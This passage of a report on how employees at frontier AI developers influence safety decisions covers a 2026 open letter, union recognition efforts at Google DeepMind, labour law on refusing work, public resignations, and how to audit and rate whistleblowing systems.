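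The statement soon had 1,224 signatures. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives a rough count by company: 546 people at Anthropic (9.8% of its staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and DeepMind (1.9%). The percentages are based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior people were much more likely to sign, and that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

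This makes it a weak example of workers influencing management. Amodei could delay Anthropic's next training run himself, but he signed a request for someone else to act. The signatories argue that a company that slows down alone will lose ground to less careful rivals, so only governments can arrange a lasting slowdown. That is a serious argument, but staff can also ask their own employer for something within its control, such as more time for testing.

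Vague wording helped attract signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that a phrase like "address emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security failures to the end of humanity. Zvi agreed that it was ambiguous but thought this was the right choice, because people who disagreed about the danger could all sign. But vague wording also makes it hard to tell whether anyone has met the demand, whereas the Maven signatories could check whether Google still had the contract.

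Almost a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories (267) withheld their names, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, even though signing should have carried almost no risk. Some may have signed before their employer endorsed the statement, or may have feared online abuse more than they feared their managers.

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August, and in September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to control the pace of frontier development. The statement was at most a minor cause of the pause. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face hack a week before the statement appeared, and the hack was one of the reasons OpenAI gave for the pause. The hack also alarmed many of the people who signed the statement, so it probably contributed to both the statement and the pause.

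### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

A recognised union can raise the same subject with managers every year, while a letter is over once they reply or decide not to. Staff at Google DeepMind in London began organising after Alphabet dropped its weapons pledge, according to WIRED reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). They want Google to restore the pledge, stop supplying the US and Israeli militaries, set up an independent body to oversee ethics, and give individual staff the right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

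| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Early May 2026 | Members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind vote by 98% to seek recognition. The CWU and another union, Unite, write to Google |
| 20 May | Google declines, but offers talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service |
| 12 November | After the talks fail, the unions apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, the state body that rules on recognition |
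| 1 December | Organisers are preparing for a ballot that has no public date |

CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) says that only the union's own members at DeepMind voted to unionise, although some headlines in May said that DeepMind's staff had. Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize", which was true of the staff as a whole. The unions have not published their membership numbers. If 200 of 1,000 employees had belonged to the CWU and all had voted, 98% in favour would have been 196 people, less than a fifth of the workforce.

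In their application of 12 November, the unions asked the committee to confirm that they have enough support for a ballot of all eligible staff. As of 1 December, no decision had been reported. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, writes that a vote is coming soon and that more yes than no votes would be enough. Estimates of the number of eligible staff differ, with about 1,000 in WIRED's report and 1,200 in Steinhorn's. If the company and the unions can't agree on who belongs in this group, the committee decides, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026). The committee's choice could affect the result of the vote.

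John Chadfield of the CWU says that managers ignored staff and left the talks to HR. Google's spokesman told WIRED that the company had acted in good faith throughout and listened to people who wanted a union and people who didn't. Kelly (2026) reports in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* that in early November Google let a different union, Prospect, speak to its employees across Britain. Prospect can use that access to recruit members, but it has no right to negotiate for them.

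The statutory route can take more than a year, and an AI developer can release several models in that time. The CWU applied in May 2025 to represent staff at an Apple shop in Cambridge and lost in June 2026, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026).

#### What a British union could negotiate

If the unions win the ballot, the law will require Google to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays. The two sides can agree to discuss other subjects, but the unions can't force the company to. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reported in May that business strategy and corporate governance were understood to be outside the scope of bargaining. According to Steinhorn, Google now says the same about military contracts. Google is right that the law doesn't require it to bargain over them, so winning the ballot would not by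 itself bring an ethics body or a right to refuse work.

With union recognition, staff would still have representatives whom they had chosen and managers could not replace. The unions could also appoint workplace safety representatives. Google would have to consult them about the safety of people at work, but not about the harm a model might do to the public.

The unions' greater power would be the threat of a strike. British law protects strikers only after a ballot and notice to the employer, and only if their dispute is mainly about matters such as terms of employment, working conditions or the allocation of work. A strike over whom Google sells to might fail that last test. Strikers would have a better case if they demanded a right to refuse military projects, because that concerns their own duties.

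Steinhorn argues that DeepMind's researchers have unusual leverage because they are so hard to replace. Raters have far less.

#### What US labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees in the United States who act together for "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. In 1962 the Supreme Court applied the Act to seven workers who had walked out of a machine shop because it was bitterly cold. The Act would normally also protect engineers who jointly complain that a launch deadline keeps them working through the night.

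Protection is much weaker when the danger is to someone else. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board ruled against nursing-home employees who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because they had acted out of concern for the patients rather than their own working conditions. Public criticism of a product is also risky. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld a television company's dismissal of technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking its programmes without mentioning their labour dispute.

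Staff who want to publish a letter about a dangerous model would therefore be safer if they could truthfully connect it to their own work, for example by writing that managers are pressing them to sign off tests they have not finished. If they described only the public danger, they might have to rely on whistleblower law instead.

The act excludes independent contractors, managers and supervisors. A senior researcher who directs a team could count as a supervisor, so some of the people with the most influence may have no protection. An employer with a recognised union must negotiate over pay, hours and working conditions, but not over decisions at the core of its business, which would probably include the release of a model.

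### Refusing work

A right to refuse would let a DeepMind engineer stay out of a military project while colleagues carried on with it, whereas stop-work authority would let the engineer halt everyone's work on it. In a "research strike", staff would pressure management by collectively withholding work expected to improve core products such as Gemini significantly.

| | Right to refuse | Stop-work authority | Research strike |
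|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | One person's part in the task | The whole activity | Improvements to important products |
| Usual reason | Conscience | A danger that someone needs to check | A demand that managers have rejected |
| When work resumes | When the worker chooses | When a named person finds it safe | When the strikers win or give up |
| How managers can respond | Give the task to someone else | Restart, after a check | Negotiate, wait or withhold pay |

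Some workers already have narrow rights to refuse work. California protects employees who refuse to break the law, and Anthropic's rules protect staff who refuse to breach its safety policy. British law protects employees who take appropriate steps to protect themselves "or other persons" from a danger that they reasonably believe to be serious and imminent. In 1999 an appeal tribunal held that this could cover a chef who refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat, because the restaurant's customers were other persons. A tester could make a similar argument about a model due for release that afternoon, but it would be much harder to make about a contract that might lead to harm years later.

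DeepMind's organisers want a wider right, Steinhorn reports, which would let them withdraw from work on technology that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance. Such a right is difficult to apply because one general-purpose model can serve both a hospital and an army. An engineer who makes Gemini better at reading images improves it for both, and there may be no separate military project to refuse. Sofia Liguori worked on electrical grids at DeepMind but still concluded that she could not stay at a company doing military work.

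A single refusal also rarely changes a decision, because if one of twelve engineers declines a task, the other eleven can do it. But when the only three people who understand a system all decline, the work stops, and their right to refuse is close to a veto. Managers may then try to spread the knowledge more widely, or avoid hiring people who seem likely to refuse.

Refusal can make a project less safe, because the people with the most doubts leave it and the rest stop hearing objections. A company could limit this by telling whoever approves the release how many people declined to work on it, and why, without giving names. Three refusals for the same technical reason, for example, would be worth investigating.

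In May, DeepMind staff in several countries were considering research strikes, according to Computer Weekly. Strikes suit research because a missed improvement does not cut off any customers, but this also means managers might take months to notice. Strikers would also need to keep monitoring and safety work going to avoid creating the danger they were protesting about.

American employees who stay at work but refuse some of their duties generally lose the protection they would have in a full strike, and British employers can withhold pay from people who do only part of their job. Liguori avoided the question by acting alone. When Google announced its Pentagon deal, she used sick leave and holiday to stop working, which she called a personal sick-out. Her later view was that petitions had not been enough. "We should have gone on strike this year," she says in HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer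 Who Quit Over Gaza*.

### Resigning in public

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pre-training researcher, announced on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked until July, was acting responsibly, and that they were "gambling with our lives". His posts drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*.

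Colleagues still at Anthropic supported much of what Coxon said. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years, but said that current models pose relatively little risk. He could say these things without resigning, which suggests that Anthropic tolerates considerable open criticism, at least from senior staff.

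Members of Congress responded the next day. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the posts "highly concerning", and independent senator Bernie Sanders repeated his call for a pause. Representative Ted Lieu used the posts to argue for a bill he already supported. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill.

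That credit is hard to justify from the timing alone. Cruz and Sanders were both working on AI legislation before Coxon resigned, and the Hugging Face hack had already alarmed Congress. Coxon probably made the subject more urgent for a few weeks, but Republican senators still blocked an attempt to fast-track two AI safety bills in November.

Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier appeared four days after Coxon's resignation. Amodei had signed the July statement, so he did not need Coxon to persuade him, though the publicity may have affected when he published. Coxon gave a very general warning and did not ask Anthropic to repeat a particular test or delay a particular model, so the company had no specific decision to reverse.

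#### A contract that changed after two resignations

The resignations at DeepMind in October offer better evidence of cause and effect. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who left over Google's military work, had signed a confidentiality agreement that barred him for life from criticising the company. He says that he objected to it in a formal protected disclosure in September and that nothing changed. On 21 October he published the clause, and Liguori told the BBC that she had resigned and faced a similar restriction. Dozens of employees then discussed it on an internal messaging platform.

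Nine days later, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. By 3 November Google had removed the lifelong restriction from contracts for new employees, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Existing contracts stayed the same, but by December Google was looking to amend them too, Steinhorn reports.

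The same complaint had failed in private a few weeks earlier, so the publicity very probably caused the change. It is much less clear how much Kirsch, Liguori, their former colleagues and the union campaign each contributed. Google gave up very little, since British law already prevents such a clause from blocking a protected disclosure. It kept the military contracts, which were the reason Kirsch and Liguori had resigned.

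Alex Turner, a safety researcher, left DeepMind in June after campaigning inside the company for months against an unrestricted military deal. By his account in Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*, senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign one. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, written as turntrout, he says he was hurt most by watching leaders in AI ethics do nothing. Google says employees have dedicated channels for ethical concerns and that it prohibits retaliation. Such a channel could have passed on Turner's objection without giving him any influence over the deal.

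#### What a developer loses

A hypothetical release review illustrates Hirschman's point about losing the best critics. In a group of 20 researchers, six regularly question test results. If the company picks five of the 20 at random for each review, there is an 87% chance of including at least one of the six. If four of the six resign and their replacements never object, the chance of including a regular critic falls to 45%. The reviews will seem to go more smoothly, and managers may take this as a sign that the models have become safer.

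Outsiders can't easily measure this loss. In August, Fortune (2026) described departures from DeepMind alongside delayed models, a leadership change and the fight over defence contracts. A researcher might leave for any of these reasons, or for a higher salary, so the number of resignations is weak evidence of how many people had lost an argument over safety.

People who change jobs can influence the companies they leave or turn down. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. He benefits from this story, and Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. But a company competing for scarce researchers has a commercial reason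 to listen to candidates who reject it, which it may not have when its own staff complain but stay.

A developer could learn from resignations by letting departing safety staff speak to a board member in private, with no manager present and no exit contract to sign first. The board member could ask which decision they objected to and who else objected, and then speak to the people who are still there.

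## Auditing whether participation works

A developer can have a workers' representative, an anonymous channel and a rule that managers must answer objections, and still make every decision the same way it would have without them. An auditor therefore has to find decisions where workers knew something important and trace what happened to that knowledge.

### What to ask for

| Evidence | What an auditor can learn | How it can mislead |
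|---|---|---|
| Decision papers for recent releases, with dissents and answers | Whether objections arrived in time and got a real answer | Staff may object only by phone, or managers may write the answers after the release |
| A sample of red-team findings, traced from test log to outcome | Where findings get lost | The company's own list omits findings that never reached it |
| Reports per 1,000 workers | Whether people use the channel | Few reports may mean safety or fear |
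| Share made anonymously | Whether reporters trust the company with their names | A high share may mean fear, or just an easy web form |
| Time to first reply | Whether anyone reads the reports | An automatic message can count as a reply |
| Share substantiated (found to be likely true) | Whether investigators confirm what people report | A low share may mean weak reports or weak investigations |
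| Later careers of reporters | Retaliation that nobody complained about | Anonymous reporters are missing, and pay or ratings can fall for other reasons |
| Interviews with people who left | Problems that current staff are afraid to describe | Leavers may be angrier than most, or still bound by a contract |

The auditor should choose which releases and findings to examine, and should start from the raw test logs, because findings the company has lost track of won't be on its list of open findings. Suppose the logs contain 40 serious findings and the company has lost track of four. A random sample of ten would miss all four about 30% of the time, so the auditor would do better to trace all 40.

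### Why the number of reports is ambiguous

Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, surveyed 134 companies about whistleblower reports in the year to June 2025 (ASIC 2025). The median company received 2.2 reports per 1,000 employees, and 30 companies received none, including six with more than 2,500 employees. ASIC accepts that a company may receive no reports because staff resolve problems early in other ways, but it advises companies with no reports to check whether employees know about the reporting channel and trust it.

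Companies with at least 5,000 employees received a median of 4.5 reports per 1,000 employees where staff had regular training on the reporting channel, 1.9 where they were trained only on joining, and 0.5 where they had no training. Companies that asked staff for feedback on the channel or on speaking up also received more reports. These are correlations in unverified, self-reported figures. Still, the higher counts probably reflect greater awareness or willingness to report rather than more misconduct.

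NAVEX's commercial benchmark, *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026), gives a median of 16.5 reports per 1,000 employees in 2025, more than seven times the Australian figure. Morrison (2026) notes in *Benchmarking* that the data cover only customers that received at least ten reports. Excluding companies such as one with 2,000 workers and nine reports pushes the median up.

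Substantiation rates also depend on which reports are counted. The Australian companies substantiated 24% of reports on average, counting only those that qualified for legal protection. NAVEX's rate was between 45% and 48% in every region, according to a Mondaq account of its 2024 data. A company that substantiates 30% of its reports could therefore look good or bad depending on the benchmark it chooses.

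Investigation speed can also be a misleading measure, because an investigator who closes cases quickly may not be looking hard. The Australian companies took 49 days on average to complete an investigation. Those that averaged less than three weeks substantiated only 15% of reports, compared with 26% to 33% for the slower groups, though the fast group had only four companies.

### A worked audit

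In this invented example, a developer with 2,000 workers receives 24 reports in a year. Two of the people who filed reports say the company retaliated. Testers also record 40 serious findings, six of which lead the developer to change a release.

With 2,000 workers, the company received 24 reports, or 12 per 1,000 workers. That rate is below NAVEX's median and more than five times ASIC's. Even if the company's culture and problems stayed the same, it could by chance receive anywhere from about 15 to 34 reports in most years.

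Two allegations from 24 reporters is a rate of 8%. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 26% (the 95% interval by Wilson's method, which suits small numbers). In ASIC's survey, about 3% of the reports that qualified for protection included alleged mistreatment of a whistleblower. A company with an underlying rate of 3% would still see two or more allegations among 24 reporters in about one year in six.

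The interval accounts only for chance. It can't correct for false allegations or unreported retaliation. It also treats all 24 reports as alike, so the auditor has to read the files.

Suppose 19 of the reports concern pay, expenses or colleagues, and five concern the safety of a model. The rate of alleged retaliation among safety reporters would be 40% if both people alleging it had reported safety concerns, and zero if both had complained about expenses. Suppose also that 14 people reported anonymously and that a retaliation complaint requires a name. Only ten people could then have complained without revealing themselves, and two of them did.

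The auditor examines the two allegations. In the first, the manager recorded a poor performance rating a month before the employee's report, so the report probably didn't cause it. In the second, a tester was left out of three evaluations straight after reporting a missing test, while colleagues with the same skills took part, and the manager can't explain why. The auditor also checks the careers of the other eight named reporters and finds an engineer whose manager moved her off her project after she raised a concern. She never complained because she didn't think it would change anything.

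The rate of probable or possible retaliation is still 8%, or two of 24 reporters. But one of the two people is different, and both cases now involve safety concerns. The board can ask the managers for an explanation and offer the two workers their previous roles back.

#### The 40 test findings

Six of the 40 findings changed a release, or 15%. Two companies could have the same percentage and handle findings very differently:

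| Outcome | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a release | 6 | 6 |
| Fixed and retested before anyone had to decide on the release | 26 | 4 |
| Accepted by a senior person, with written reasons | 8 | 9 |
| No answer on file | 0 | 21 |

Company A rarely had to change a release because its engineers fixed most faults early. Company B ignored more than half of its serious findings. A company where 30 of 40 findings changed a release wouldn't necessarily be better than either, since it might be testing too late.

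The auditor also needs to know who decided which findings were serious. If the product team can lower a rating, some of the worst findings may be missing from the 40. For the six that changed a release, the auditor should check whether the company would have made the change anyway, perhaps because a customer had found the same fault. The auditor should also consider the size of each change, since delaying a launch by an afternoon and removing a dangerous feature would both count. Where managers accepted a risk because they judged the harm unlikely, the auditor should check whether that harm occurred after the release.

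### How public ratings work

Outsiders can't read a company's case files, so public ratings rely mostly on what companies publish or say about themselves.

AIWI rates only transparency. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than that it has a policy. At Level 1, it publishes the policy, including who can report, how investigations work and what protection people get. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how well the system works, such as the number of reports, retaliation complaints and staff survey results. AIWI's table puts OpenAI at Level 1 and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral at Level 0. No company reaches Level 2. By comparison, about 80% of the companies in ASIC's survey said their policies were public.

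The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) has three whistleblowing indicators: how much of a company's whistleblowing policy is public, how good the policy is, and the company's track record. To assess the policy's quality, the institute scores 29 items from 0 to 10, using public documents and companies' survey answers. The items come from international standards, the EU's whistleblower directive and concerns specific to AI. A company scores zero on any item for which there is no information.

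| Average policy score out of 10 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The other four companies scored 0.5 or less in July. All nine scored zero on measuring whether their systems work, on independent certification, and on checking for at least 12 months after an investigation whether people who made reports face retaliation.

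Some of the improvement reflects new rules. Anthropic told the institute that in February 2026 it had revised the December 2025 version of its reporting policy, adding reporting channels and a way to ask informally about a possible breach. The company's broader whistleblowing policy is still unpublished, which may be why the institute counts Anthropic's policy as public and AIWI does not.

Other changes probably come from the scoring. Google told the institute that nothing had changed since the previous year, yet its average rose. Its score for two-way anonymous reporting fell from 10 in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) to 0, while its score for protecting people who handle reports rose from 0 to 8. A difference of a few tenths between two companies therefore deserves little attention.

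A policy can also score highly and still have gaps. OpenAI received full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, although its deadlines don't apply to safety concerns. Meta's score for AI-specific protection rose from 0 to 8. Meta told the institute that its policy covered breaches of its safety framework, but that it was still developing a procedure for reporting them.

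The third indicator comes closest to measuring what happens in practice. The institute collects press reports and court cases about dismissals, restrictive contracts, leaks and safety-related departures. Its standard for good practice includes no credible retaliation case in the past two years and an anonymised survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The evidence it lists for the nine companies includes no such survey.

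Meta's record shows how practice can differ from written policy. An arbitration ruling bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir about the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. The institute says Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement undermines its reasonable policy scores. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, the institute found no reported incidents. That could mean nobody suffered retaliation, or that nobody was able to tell a journalist about it.

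Experts from a panel of seven then grade each company's governance as a whole. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. The grades cover the company's legal structure as well as whistleblowing, and each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, four months before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

The December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues also scored speak-up culture. Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, both received 90%. Besides its anonymous channel, Anthropic had promised that reports about the officer in charge could go to the board and that it would not use contracts that stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. G42 had described clear reporting channels.

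A score of 90% for culture, like the study's other scores, measures only written commitments, not how people behave. The study also left out separate documents such as OpenAI's reporting policy. The paper discloses that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped write G42's framework.

The ratings aren't fully independent of one another either, since AIWI supported the institute's research on policy quality. They are most useful for finding missing rules. A reader can learn from a rating that a company has no appeals procedure, but not whether the company would treat an appeal fairly.

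### Who can audit credibly

ASIC, a regulator, surveyed far more companies than any rating of AI developers has covered, but it did not check the answers or ask for details of individual cases. Legal authority is therefore not enough for an auditor, who also needs to see the original files, understand the tests, and be free to report an unwelcome result.

Few organisations can audit every part of worker participation alone. An accounting firm can check whether every report received a reply but may not recognise a safety test that was too easy. An embedded evaluator can judge the test but may have little experience investigating retaliation. A company could appoint a technical evaluator and an employment investigator jointly. The company's internal audit team could help them find records, but its members may fear the same managers as other employees do.

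The company will normally pay the auditors, so the terms of their appointment matter. A committee of the board could appoint them for a fixed term, with the agreement of the workers' elected representatives. The auditors would choose the cases and the people to interview, and managers would not learn who had spoken to them. If the company ended the contract early or withheld files, the auditors could say so publicly. They would give the full report to the board and publish a shorter one.

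Such reviews are uncommon even in ordinary companies. In ASIC's survey, 30% of respondents never reviewed whether their whistleblower programme worked, and only about 19% used an outside organisation for any part of the review.

### What a company can publish

The Future of Life Institute points out that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish whistleblowing statistics every year. But a frontier developer may receive so few safety reports that publishing statistics could identify the people who made them.

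The developer in the worked audit could safely publish its total of 24 reports. If it also announced that 19 had nothing to do with models, readers could calculate that five were safety reports. A breakdown by team might then identify the people who made them. The developer could instead combine three years of safety reports, avoid breakdowns by team or month, and replace any number below five with "fewer than five". It would have to check that readers couldn't work out the hidden number from the other totals.

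Publishing outcomes can identify the people who made reports, too. If the company writes that a report delayed a release, and it delayed only one release that year, everyone on that project will know which report it means. The company could instead publish one combined count of releases that changed because of staff reports, written objections or red-team findings. Before publicly describing any case, it should show the wording to the person who made the report, through the anonymous platform if necessary.

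The company can publish some figures with much less risk, such as the median time to a first reply from a person and the results of an anonymous staff survey about the channel. It should include the survey's response rate, because frightened people may not answer. It can also publish how many serious test findings were fixed, accepted or still open at release, since these numbers describe the model and need not reveal who found the fault.

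Normally, only the auditors and the board should see the details of retaliation cases. The auditors could state publicly whether they found credible cases and whether the company remedied them. Readers would have to trust these statements, which is another reason for workers to have a say in choosing the auditors.
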